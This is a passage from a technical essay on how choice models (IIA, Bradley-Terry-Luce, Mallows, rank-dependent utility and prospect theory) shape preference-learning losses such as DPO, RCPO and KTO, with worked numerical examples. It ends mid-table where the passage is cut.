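The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this prediction in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers replaced with buses. Suppose that commuters can go by car or by blue bus, and half choose each. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. According to Blavatskyy (2023), the expected result is that the car keeps its share and the blue bus loses half of its passengers to the red one.

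IIA rules this out because it requires the odds of car against blue bus to stay at 1 to 1. Travellers don't care about the colour of the bus, so the odds of red against blue are also 1 to 1, and each option must be chosen a third of the time.

| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| After, under IIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, by common sense | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

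The problem is the assumption of independent noise, not random utility itself. Someone who feels like taking a bus today will like both buses more than usual, so the noise on the two buses is correlated.

The same problem arises with text. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, use the example of a model that guesses someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular answers, adding "feline" should not make people less likely to choose "dog". They argue that human preferences for text cannot satisfy IIA, because almost any message can be reworded without changing its meaning.

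They report a case where this reverses a reward model's scores. Each menu contained one answer from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and three from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. Even when a large majority of annotators preferred the GPT-4 style, the reward model gave higher scores to the GPT-3.5 answers. For example, if 60 per cent of people prefer the informative style and pick at random among the three informative answers, each of those answers gets 20 per cent of the choices and the concise answer gets 40 per cent. A model that assumes IIA then scores the concise answer higher than each informative one by ln 2, or 0.69. If the same people had compared the concise answer with just one informative answer, the informative answer would have scored higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. With three interchangeable informative answers, the reversal happens whenever the majority is smaller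 than 75 per cent.

### What pairs leave open

Developers cannot, in general, detect correlated noise in pairwise preference data and correct for it. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this, assuming normal noise that can have any pattern of correlation. For three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give exactly the same choice probabilities for every pair.

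In the bus example, if all three options have the same average utility, people split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlation between the two buses' noise. But the correlation does affect the choice among all three. With normal noise of equal variance, and the car's noise independent of the buses', the car's share is 33 per cent if the buses' noise is uncorrelated, 38 per cent if the correlation is 0.5, 45 per cent if it is 0.9, and 50 per cent if it is 1.

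Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that choices of the best of three options are enough to determine the average utilities and the correlations, except for the zero point and the scale. The probability of choosing one option over another determines the gap between their average utilities, measured in standard deviations of the difference between their utilities. The three-way choices then determine how strongly these differences are correlated. For a larger set of options, the proof links the triples through the pairs they share.

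### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, and these votes are used to give each model a single BTL score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, test whether one score per model is enough.

Their test relies on a trace that correlated noise can leave in pairs. When two options share most of their noise, it cancels in the comparison, so the better one wins more often than the scores imply. Because votes alone cannot show which pairs have correlated noise, Bakshi and colleagues classified pairs by the models' origins before looking at any votes. They then fitted

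log-odds of i over j = k · (s_i − s_j)

where s is a model's score and k measures how decisive the votes are. They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of relatives. The BTL model requires k to be 1 for every pair. The main dataset contained 1.8 million votes on 129 models from 2023 and 2024. After excluding ties and pairs with few votes, they had 1.14 million votes.

| Relation | k, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | k, 2025 votes |
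|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their decisive votes, which breaks the product rule because their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent.

The 2025 data contain far fewer votes. Together, the three multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain, but the evidence for each one alone is weak. Related models tie more often than unrelated ones, and when Bakshi and colleagues kept all ties in the 2023–24 analysis, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.21, while those for size and lab barely changed. In both periods, similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did, which fits the idea that people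 judge near-copies on the few details that differ. But the votes could also be explained by voters disagreeing about features that related models share.

Correcting for relatedness barely changes the leaderboard. In the main dataset, no model moved by more than 8 points on the Arena's scale or by more than three places, and no related pair changed order. About 89 per cent of votes are between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the scores. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. On votes held back from fitting, the standard scores put the log-odds between related models about 9 per cent too close to even. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left a bias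 of about 2.5 points however many there were. When the researchers applied the correction to newer models without refitting it, they could not establish that it improved the predicted odds.

These results do not transfer directly to reward models, because an Arena score averages over prompts while a reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt. If the effect did carry over, two samples from the same policy would be near-copies, and DPO's single β would give the wrong reward gap between them. Bakshi and colleagues tested for this effect in human comparisons of summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same policy. The multiplier fell to 1.02 in the data meant for training reward models, and they call the test inconclusive.

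### Menus with language-model judges

Arena voters see only two answers, so their votes cannot show whether a near-copy of an answer takes choices mainly from that answer. Bakshi and colleagues tested this using language models as judges. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models picked the best answer from menus of two or three, making about 138,000 judgements.

Each test menu contained answers from two closely related models and one unrelated model, the outsider. The control menu replaced one of the related models with another unrelated model of similar strength. Under IIA, this replacement should not change the odds of the outsider against the remaining related model. In the experiment, the log-odds were 0.10 higher on average when both related models were present (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.16). The effect is in the direction that Debreu's example predicts, but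 it is small. In the bus example, replacing an unrelated but equally popular option with a second bus would raise the log-odds of car against blue bus by ln 2, or 0.69.

The researchers also fitted a nested logit, a choice model that groups similar options. Its similarity parameter λ is 1 when IIA holds and approaches 0 as the options in a group become perfect substitutes. If two related answers and an outsider all have equal utility, the outsider's share is

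P(outsider) = 1/(1 + 2^λ)

The outsider's share is a third when λ is 1 and approaches a half as λ approaches 0. The researchers estimated λ for each judge, separately for versions and for sizes. Seven of the eight estimates were between 0.81 and 0.94, which would give the outsider 34 to 36 per cent. The other was Claude Haiku 5.5's estimate for models of different sizes, which was 1.21. For that judge, the larger sibling took choices from the outsider instead.

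Part of the effect may come from pooling different prompts. Suppose two siblings are strong on coding and weak on letters. A judge is nine times as likely to choose a given sibling as the outsider on coding prompts, and a ninth as likely on letters. IIA holds on every prompt. When choices are pooled over equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the outsider and one sibling split them evenly in a pair, but on a menu with both siblings, the outsider gets 44 per cent and each sibling 28. A reward model can handle this because it takes the prompt as input. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval that included zero, although two judges showed a clear shift of 0.12.

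Using language models let the researchers control the menus and the order of the answers, but the results from these four models don't show how people choose. Language models can favour an answer for its position or length, and people may notice different details when they compare near-copies. The closest human evidence comes from the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. People's ratings of related answers tended to rise and fall together, as correlated noise predicts. But the shift in choices was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

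### From a menu to a loss

Developers who collect longer rankings usually reduce them to pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) proposes Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), which trains directly on the best answer from a menu or on a ranking of the top few. RCPO follows DPO's derivation but uses a different choice model. The developer starts with a formula for the probability of each choice from a menu, given the rewards, and replaces the rewards with the policy's log-ratios. Maximum likelihood then gives the loss.

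Write r_θ(y) for β ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the implied reward of answer y. The multinomial logit model, which extends BTL to larger menus, assumes independent Gumbel noise on every answer. If a person picks y_w from a menu S, the loss is

L = −E[ln(exp(r_θ(y_w)) / Σ exp(r_θ(y)))]

where the sum runs over every answer in S. With two answers, this is the DPO loss. For a ranking, the model treats the person as choosing the best answer, removing it, and choosing again from the rest, so the loss adds one such term for each choice.

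Tang and Feng's other example belongs to a family of models named after the statistician Colin Mallows. It assumes that each prompt has a central ranking of the answers and that people's own rankings scatter around it. Greater departures from the central ranking are less likely, at a rate set by a number φ between 0 and 1. With a measure of distance called the reverse major index, the probability of choosing y from a menu of n answers is

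P(y from S) = φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1))

where d is the number of answers on the menu that the central ranking places above y. Utilities do not appear in the formula. In a pair, people choose the better answer with probability 1/(1 + φ), however much better it is.

The denominator does not depend on the policy, so maximum likelihood gives

L = E[−ln φ(x) · d]

where d now counts the answers whose implied reward exceeds that of the chosen one. This loss changes only in jumps, which gives training no slope to follow. Tang and Feng therefore replace each count with a logistic curve:

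L = E[−ln φ(x) · Σ σ(r_θ(y) − r_θ(y_w))]

where the sum runs over the answers that the person did not choose. They do not fit φ to choices. Instead they estimate it from how concentrated the language model's own predictions are, so prompts with more predictable answers get more weight.

Suppose a labeler picks B from a menu of A, B and C, and φ is 0.5. The policy ranks A first, B second and C third. The table compares the losses when A leads B by 1 and by 4.

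| Implied rewards of A, B, C | Logit loss | Mallows loss, exact | Mallows loss, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 4.02 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

As A's lead grows, B's probability under the logit model falls from 24 per cent to under 2 per cent, so a choice of B becomes very surprising. Under the Mallows model it stays at 29 per cent. The exact Mallows loss depends only on the order of the answers, and the smoothed loss cannot exceed 1.39 on this menu, so a single mistaken label does limited damage.

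For pairs, the smoothed Mallows loss is the sigmoid loss multiplied by a weight for each prompt, so it also tends to push scores apart without limit whenever the split is uneven. Maximum likelihood under the Mallows model justifies the loss with jumps. Replacing the jumps with a logistic curve is an engineering choice, and it makes the sizes of the gaps between scores matter again.

Neither loss solves Debreu's problem. The multinomial logit assumes IIA, and the Mallows model departs from IIA based on the options' rank, not their similarity. Suppose that in the Mallows model φ is 0.5 and the blue bus ranks above the car, so that a third of commuters drive. Adding a red bus that also ranks above the car reduces the share of drivers to 14 per cent. If the buses are equally popular, IIA would give 20 per cent, but intuitively the share should stay at a third. Tang and Feng list the nested logit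 among the models that could fit their framework, but they do not test it.

### Benchmark gains and the theory of choice

Tang and Feng trained three language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on about 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote five answers, and a separate reward model ranked them. For pairwise methods, they kept only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers.

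They compared the results with DPO, IPO, SimPO and six other existing methods on two public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, and also gives a win rate corrected for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison against an older GPT-4 on 500 technical problems. GPT-4.1 mini was the main judge, and GPT-5 mini also judged Arena-Hard. The table shows win rates in per cent for Llama.

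| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5 mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| SimPO | 38.8 | 44.2 | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| Logit, best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Logit, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

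The top-two Mallows method beat DPO by almost 13 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by less than one point after the correction for length, which suggests that longer answers account for much of the gain. On Arena-Hard, its lead over DPO disappeared with the other judge. It had the highest uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 score for Gemma and Mistral. However, DPO beat it for Gemma after the length correction, and SimPO beat it for Mistral on Arena-Hard.

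The experiment had no human annotators, so even a clear win would be poor evidence that annotators choose as the Mallows model describes. A reward model scored the answers, and the researchers sorted them by score. These rankings have no random variation, so they follow neither choice model. They also cannot reproduce the reversal that Xu and colleagues describe, because a fixed ranking never splits votes among near-copies. The reversal could occur with human labelers, especially when all five answers come from the same language model.

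DPO and the pairwise Mallows method trained on the same pairs, so richer feedback cannot explain the difference between them. The gains may instead come from the Mallows loss, which limits the penalty for each record and gives more weight to some prompts. Either feature could help whether or not the theory is true. Tang and Feng suggest that the method may do well because it is robust to noise and to a wrong choice model.

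A direct test would fit the choice models to some human choices and use them to predict others. Comparisons between two answers already count against the Mallows model, which implies that, on a given prompt, two people agree equally often whether the answers are close in quality or far apart. In the summary comparisons that Rafailov and colleagues collected, people agreed far more often when one summary came from a much weaker method.

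## Rank-dependent utility as a source of training objectives

The choice models covered so far assign a utility to each answer without modeling where it comes from. But a student who sends the blunt reply doesn't know how the professor will react, and neither does the labeler. Theories of choice under risk describe how people value an option when its outcome is uncertain. The standard theory, expected utility, weights each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. In rank-dependent utility (RDU), which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, an outcome's weight also depends on its rank among the possible outcomes.

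### Decision weights

List the outcomes from the best, x_1, to the worst, x_n, and let P_i be the probability of getting x_i or something better. A probability-weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, turns these probabilities into decision weights:

h_i = w(P_i) − w(P_(i−1)), with P_0 = 0

The value of the gamble is then

V = h_1 u(x_1) + … + h_n u(x_n)

If w(p) = p, rank-dependent utility reduces to expected utility. Menahem Yaari's 1987 version keeps utility proportional to money, so w alone represents a person's attitude to risk.

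Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 0.2, $50 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so the chance of at least $50 is 0.8. In an example from *Humanline* (2025), a person treats the cumulative probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.3 and 0.8. The weight on $100 is then 0.3, and the weight on $50 is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. If utility equals money, the gamble is worth $55 to this person, although its average payment is $50. A more cautious person might transform each cumulative probability p by w(p) = p². The weights are then 0.04 on $100, 0.60 on $50 and 0.36 on nothing, and the gamble is worth $34.

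The weight the cautious person gives to a 60 per cent chance of $50 depends on what the other 40 per cent pays. The weight is 0.36 if that 40 per cent pays nothing, because $50 is then the best outcome, and 0.84 if it pays $100, because $50 is then the worst.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known problem for expected utility in 1953. Imagine a draw from a hundred tickets, with these prizes:

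| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2, and option 4 to option 3. No utilities can produce both choices under expected utility. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in options 1 and 2, and the same in options 3 and 4, so they cancel. The remaining tickets, 1 to 11, offer the same choice in both pairs.

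RDU allows both choices. With w(p) = p² again, and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the four options are worth 1, 0.990, 0.012 and 0.020. Raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.0021.

These choices violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if two options share an outcome for some tickets, replacing it with another shared outcome should not change the preference between them. RDU keeps a weaker version, which applies only if the tickets have the same payoff ranking in all the options involved (economists call such options comonotonic). The Allais options don't meet this condition because tickets 12 to 100 pay more than ticket 1 in option 2 and less than ticket 1 in option 3.

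*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) derives the same pair of Allais choices without weighting probabilities, provided the utilities for gains and losses satisfy two inequalities. The choices are therefore evidence against expected utility, but not specifically for RDU.

### Is it rational to choose this way?

If w describes how people misjudge probabilities, the Allais choices are mistakes. *Humanline* treats w roughly this way, as a map from real to perceived probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends another reading in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). On her account, a person can know exactly how likely each ticket is and still care about features of the whole gamble, such as its worst outcome or the spread between its outcomes. Expected utility lets people differ in what they want and what they believe, and Buchak argues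 that they may also differ in how much a gain in the best case should make up for a loss in the worst. She uses w to represent this attitude.

Suppose someone wants two goods, and each is worth the same to them whether or not they have the other. One gamble gives them one good if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. Another gives them both goods on heads and neither on tails. Under expected utility theory, they must be indifferent between the two gambles. Buchak argues from cases like this that a person can reasonably prefer the first gamble because it guarantees them one of the goods, even if they don't value a second good any less than a first.

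Defenders of independence reply that only one ticket will come up, so what the other tickets would have paid should not affect how good the result is. Buchak answers that a guarantee is a property of the whole option, not of any single ticket. Richard Pettigrew, in *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015), argues that expected utility can accommodate the same preferences if the description of an outcome includes the risk that led to it. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million is then a different outcome from winning nothing in a long-shot lottery. This preserves the expected utility formula, but a theory that allows such descriptions without limit rules out very few preferences.

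Another objection concerns choices made in stages. Suppose our cautious person first learns whether the ticket is one of numbers 12 to 100, which pay $1 million. If it isn't, they choose between a sure million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. In advance, they prefer planning to take the sure million (option 1) to planning to gamble (option 2). But if they reach the choice, the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)², or 1.65, against 1 for the sure million, so they gamble. A person who foresees this values the arrangement at 0.990 and would trade it for a sure prize worth 0.995. That prize is less than the $1 million they would have received, whichever ticket came up, by following the plan to take the sure million. R. A. Briggs raises this objection against Buchak in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015).

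Edward McClennen replies to arguments of this type that a rational person can adopt the better plan and stick to it. Mark Machina replies that risks a person has already run still count when they evaluate what is left. Both replies remove the loss but require the person to let tickets that can no longer come up influence the choice. A defender of RDU can also accept the loss as an ordinary consequence of having preferences that will predictably change. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a different difficulty in *Risk Writ Large* (2017). People face many other risks alongside any one gamble, and once a description of the Allais options includes those risks, Buchak's formula may no longer recommend the cautious choice that motivated it.

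Philosophers have not settled whether RDU is rational. The staged draw seems to me the most serious problem for RDU as a standard of rationality, but it is not an objection to RDU as a description of how people choose, since they may well behave this way.

### From decision weights to a training loss

RDU suggests a way to combine losses. Training normally minimises a plain average over records, and a developer can replace it with a rank-weighted one. Suppose three records have losses of 1, 2 and 6. The mean is 3. For w(p) = p², the probability of doing at least as well as the best record is 1/3, so its weight is 1/9. The middle record gets 4/9 − 1/9, or 3/9, and the worst gets 5/9. The weighted loss is

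(5/9) × 6 + (3/9) × 2 + (1/9) × 1 ≈ 4.11

The worst record now pulls on the model five times as hard as the best.

Financial mathematicians call averages of this kind spectral risk measures. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, define them as

ρ(X) = ∫ Q(q) φ(q) dq

where q runs from 0 to 1, Q(q) is the loss that a fraction q of cases do not exceed, and φ is a weight that integrates to one and never falls as q rises. The weights in the example come from φ(q) = 2q. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the case where φ is zero except over the worst cases, which all count equally.

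| Rule | Weights on losses 6, 2, 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |
| CVaR, worst two thirds | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 4 |
| w(p) = p² | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 4.11 |
| CVaR, worst third | 1, 0, 0 | 6 |

Buchak's arguments do not directly apply to such a loss. They concern a person who will get only one of several possible outcomes, whereas all three records are in the dataset and the model incurs a loss on each. Giving extra weight to the worst record is closer to a judgement about fairness between cases than to an attitude to risk.

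Rank weighting also distorts the reward model if a developer applies it to preference records. Suppose 80 per cent of people choose A, and the developer applies the weights from w(p) = p² to the log loss for this pair. For any forecast above one half, a choice of A gives the lower loss, so it ranks as the better outcome and its weight is 0.8², or 0.64. The best forecast is then 0.64 instead of 0.8, and the fitted reward gap is 0.58 instead of 1.39. If 70 per cent choose A, the best forecast is exactly one half, and the reward model scores the two answers equally. As with the unequal weights that Gans studied, the weighted loss is no longer proper. The remedy is also similar, in that the developer can train the reward model with the ordinary log loss and apply rank weights only to the policy's possible outputs.

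### Human-aligned risk

*On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (Leqi, Prasad and Ravikumar, 2019) applies rank-dependent weights to supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. It uses an inverse S-shaped weighting function from cumulative prospect theory but leaves out the reference point and loss aversion that the theory adds to rank-dependent weights. The result is Yaari's version of RDU, applied to losses. The parameter b controls the function's curvature, and b = 1 gives the plain average. At b = 0.3, the value used in the paper on real data, an example in the middle of the loss distribution gets 0.3 times the weight it has in the plain average, and one at either extreme gets 2.4 times that weight.

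In their illustration, one model loses 100 in 5 per cent of cases and nothing otherwise, while another always loses 5.01. The first has the lower average loss, at 5, but with b = 0.3 its weighted risk is about 11, so the second ranks better. But the function also magnifies rare good results. A model that loses 100 in 95 per cent of cases and nothing otherwise has a weighted risk of about 89, so it ranks better than a model that always loses 94. No spectral measure in Chittepu and colleagues' sense would rank this gamble on a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the loss above the certain loss of 94.

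Leqi and colleagues expected their loss to protect small groups from very bad predictions. On simulated data with a 5 per cent minority, it gave the minority a lower error than ordinary training did. CVaR lowered the minority's error further when it focused on a small enough tail, but it raised the majority's error more. On records used to predict reoffending, the new loss made the worst error rates more alike across groups but raised error rates overall. When it was used to classify faces by gender, accuracy fell from 87.7 to 87.5 per cent, and most of the fairness measures improved by less than their variation between runs. According to NeurIPS's 2019 summary of the reviews, several reviewers did not find it entirely clear why the method should improve fairness.

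*A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) credits Leqi and colleagues with the first attempt to learn with such risks, and describes their study as purely empirical. In later theoretical work, *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (2022) proves guarantees that hold for a family of risk measures at once, and *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization* (2023) treats spectral and human-aligned losses as cases of one optimisation problem.

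Researchers have since applied rank weights to language models, mainly to limit harm. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses human ratings to tune a setting so that a rank-weighted risk of the model's outputs stays below a target with a stated level of confidence. The Safe RLHF method learns helpfulness and harmfulness from separate preference data and limits the average harm, or cost, of the policy's answers. Chittepu and colleagues instead compare the policy's whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy, and prove that reweighting this comparison controls spectral risks. They report less harmful answers than Safe RLHF's, with competitive helpfulness.

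The practical constraint that Chittepu and colleagues use adds up only the improvements, and they acknowledge that it does not by itself guarantee lower costs throughout the distribution. If the reference policy's costs are 1, 2 and 6 and the trained policy's are 0, 0 and 7, the average improvement under the unweighted constraint is 1, although the worst cost has risen from 6 to 7. Putting all the weight on the worst third would catch this. The weights express the developer's tolerance for harm. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this tolerance should be lower for a medical system than for a general assistant, but they do not estimate it from labelers' choices.

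### What a pairwise loss would need

Random utility determines how to score a single comparison, because it gives the probability that a person chooses A over B. RDU determines how to combine the uncertain outcomes of one option into a value. On its own it predicts that people always choose the option with the higher value, so a developer who wants a loss for preference records must add a theory of noise. The simplest addition is the logistic link:

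P(A over B) = σ(V(A) − V(B))

Suppose reply A leads to a utility of 1 for certain, and reply B leads to a utility of 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Under expected utility, B is worth 1.2, and people choose A 45 per cent of the time. Under RDU with the weighting function w(p) = p², B is worth 0.72, and they choose A 57 per cent of the time. A developer who fits expected utility to the RDU choices will estimate the utility of B's good result as 1.2 instead of 2. This estimate mixes how much people want the result with how they feel about risk.

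Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, use a loss of this form for robots that move among pedestrians. Their value function comes from cumulative prospect theory, so it has rank-dependent weights, a reference point and loss aversion. They simulated 50 possible outcomes for each scene and action, then trained two learners on artificial users' comparisons of actions. One learner assumed that users followed prospect theory, and the other assumed expected utility. The prospect-theory learner chose better actions when the users followed prospect theory, but the expected-utility learner did better when they followed expected utility. The experiment shows that assuming the wrong theory of choice can worsen a learner's performance, but it had no human participants.

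No one appears to have published a pairwise loss for language models derived directly from RDU. *Humanline* applies probability weighting to language models, but it works within prospect theory and uses the weights to decide which outputs to sample. One obstacle is that preference data lacks the information needed to compute decision weights. Tung and colleagues could compute them because they had simulated the possible results of each action, but a labeler who compares two replies to the professor does not record which reactions they imagined or how likely they thought each one was.

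### Risk-aware DPO

The closest method for language models is risk-aware DPO, by Zhang and colleagues. It replaces the ordinary average at each piece of the answer with a nested risk measure, which is sensitive to risk. The derivation allows any concave measure that rises by c when c is added to every outcome. These measures include CVaR, which weights outcomes by rank, and entropic risk, which weights them by size and so is not a form of rank-dependent utility.

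The loss on a record is −ln σ(u − δ), where u is DPO's difference in log-ratios multiplied by β. The term δ compares how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy along each of the two answers, as measured by the chosen risk function. If that function were a plain average, the drift at each piece of an answer would be a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Zhang and colleagues report a better balance between performance and drift on three datasets.

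This loss still uses the BTL model's logistic curve. The risk measure is part of the training objective, where it sets how cautiously the model should change, and does not describe how labelers weigh uncertain outcomes. Risk-aware DPO therefore gains no support from evidence that people follow RDU, and its good results are not evidence that they do.

### How well RDU predicts human valuations

A theory with a free weighting function might fit people well only because it could fit any data. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, measure both fit and flexibility. Their human data come from an earlier experiment in which 179 people gave 4,459 valuations of 25 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. A valuation was the sure amount that a person considered as good as the lottery.

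Completeness measures fit as the model's reduction in prediction error relative to predicting the lottery's average payment, divided by the reduction that TabPFN, a flexible machine-learning model, achieves. To measure restrictiveness, Fudenberg and colleagues simulated many artificial valuation rules, requiring only that each value lie between the two prizes and never fall when a prize or the chance of the better prize rose. A restrictiveness near 0 means that a model can closely fit almost all such rules, and 1 means that it fits them no better than the average payment does.

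They tested a version of RDU with u(z) = z^α and

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where γ controls the curve's shape and δ makes a person more or less optimistic. (They call it cumulative prospect theory, but with no losses at stake it is a form of RDU.)

| Model | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (α only) | 0.852 | 0.249 |
| Weighting shape only (γ) | 0.737 | 0.685 |
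| Disappointment aversion (α, δ) | 0.253 | 0.266 |
| RDU with α and γ | 0.584 | 0.976 |
| RDU with α, γ and δ | 0.123 | 0.976 |
| TabPFN | 0.014 | 1 |

Expected utility captures about a quarter of the possible improvement. Adding one parameter for the shape of the weighting function raises this to almost 98 per cent, and the model still rules out many of the artificial rules. Adding a third parameter, δ, makes the model much more flexible without improving the fit. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory in which people dislike results that fall short of their expectations, is also more flexible than the two-parameter RDU model but predicts far worse.

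Fudenberg and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model, write prediction programs from the data. When it could run code, its programs used an RDU formula for only 10 per cent of the artificial datasets but for all ten samples of the human data. This fits the other results, although the human data are public and the model may have been trained on them.

These are strong results for probability weighting, but lotteries with two prizes hardly test the dependence on rank. Each prize is either the best or the worst, so the data cannot show whether a middle outcome's weight changes with its rank, as it does in RDU. The participants also priced one lottery at a time, so their answers give little evidence about the noise in choices between two options, which a pairwise loss would have to model.

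## Prospect theory, KTO and Humanline

Rank-dependent utility changes the weight an outcome gets in a decision, but not the outcome's utility. Under this theory, a $600 bonus has the same utility for an employee who expected nothing as for one who expected $1,000. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, the value of the bonus can depend on what the employee expected. Their 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory, combines rank-dependent decision weights with a value function that treats each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point.

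### The value function

If z is the outcome and z_0 is the reference point, the value function is

v(z) = (z − z_0)^α for gains

v(z) = −λ(z_0 − z)^α for losses

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) reports median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Because λ is greater than 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Because α is less than 1, each additional dollar of gain or loss counts for less than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity. For example, the first $100 of a gain is worth 57.5 and the second is worth 48.4. With these numbers, the $600 bonus is worth about 278 to the employee who expected nothing and about −439 to the one who expected $1,000.

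*Humanline* gives the example of a gamble that wins $100 with probability 0.8 and loses $100 with probability 0.2. Its average payoff is $60, but most people would give it up for much less. Ignoring decision weights, the gamble's subjective value is 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 = 20.1, the same as that of a sure gain of about $30.

Kahneman and Tversky meant prospect theory to describe how people choose, not to advise them. In their 1979 paper, *Prospect Theory: An Analysis of Decision under Risk*, they wrote that the departures from expected utility it describes lead to unacceptable consequences, such as inconsistent preferences, and that people normally correct these when they notice them.

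### Deriving the KTO loss

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) applies prospect theory's value function to a language model's answers. To do this, Ethayarajh and colleagues had to find a counterpart for each part of the function.

KTO replaces the money in prospect theory with the log-ratio from DPO, r = ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It assumes that people judge an answer against everything else the model might have said, so the reference point z_0 is the policy's average log-ratio, which is the divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref).

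The power function caused numerical problems in training, so they replaced it with the logistic curve, which also flattens in both directions. The parameter β sets how quickly it flattens. Finally, they replaced λ with two weights, λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones. The value of an answer is

v(x, y) = λ_D σ(β(r − z_0)) if a person approved of it

v(x, y) = λ_U σ(β(z_0 − r)) if a person disapproved of it

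and the loss is L = E[λ_y − v(x, y)], where λ_y is whichever weight applies. Subtracting v from λ_y only keeps the loss from being negative.

KTO needs only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down for each answer. DPO cancels the term β ln Z(x) by comparing two answers to the same prompt. KTO can cancel it by subtracting a reference point, the policy's average reward, because at the optimum of the RLHF objective the average and each answer's reward both contain this term.

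In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because each small batch of records shares a single estimate of z_0, which cannot cancel a term that varies from prompt to prompt. Sampling from the policy is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues compute this estimate by pairing each prompt with an answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and using zero if the average is negative.

In the earlier example of two replies to the professor, suppose the reference policy gives each reply a probability of 0.2. One user gives A a thumbs-up, another gives B a thumbs-down, and β and both weights are 1. If training moves the policy to 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B and leaves the other answers unchanged, the log-ratios are 0.405 and −0.693, and z_0 is 0.052. The loss is then 1 − σ(0.405 − 0.052) = 0.413 on A and 1 − σ(0.052 + 0.693) = 0.322 on B. The table also includes the starting point and the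 earlier policy that gave A 0.03 and B 0.01, with the remaining probability on answers that nobody had compared.

| Probabilities of A and B | KTO loss on A | KTO loss on B | KTO average | DPO loss if A beat B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
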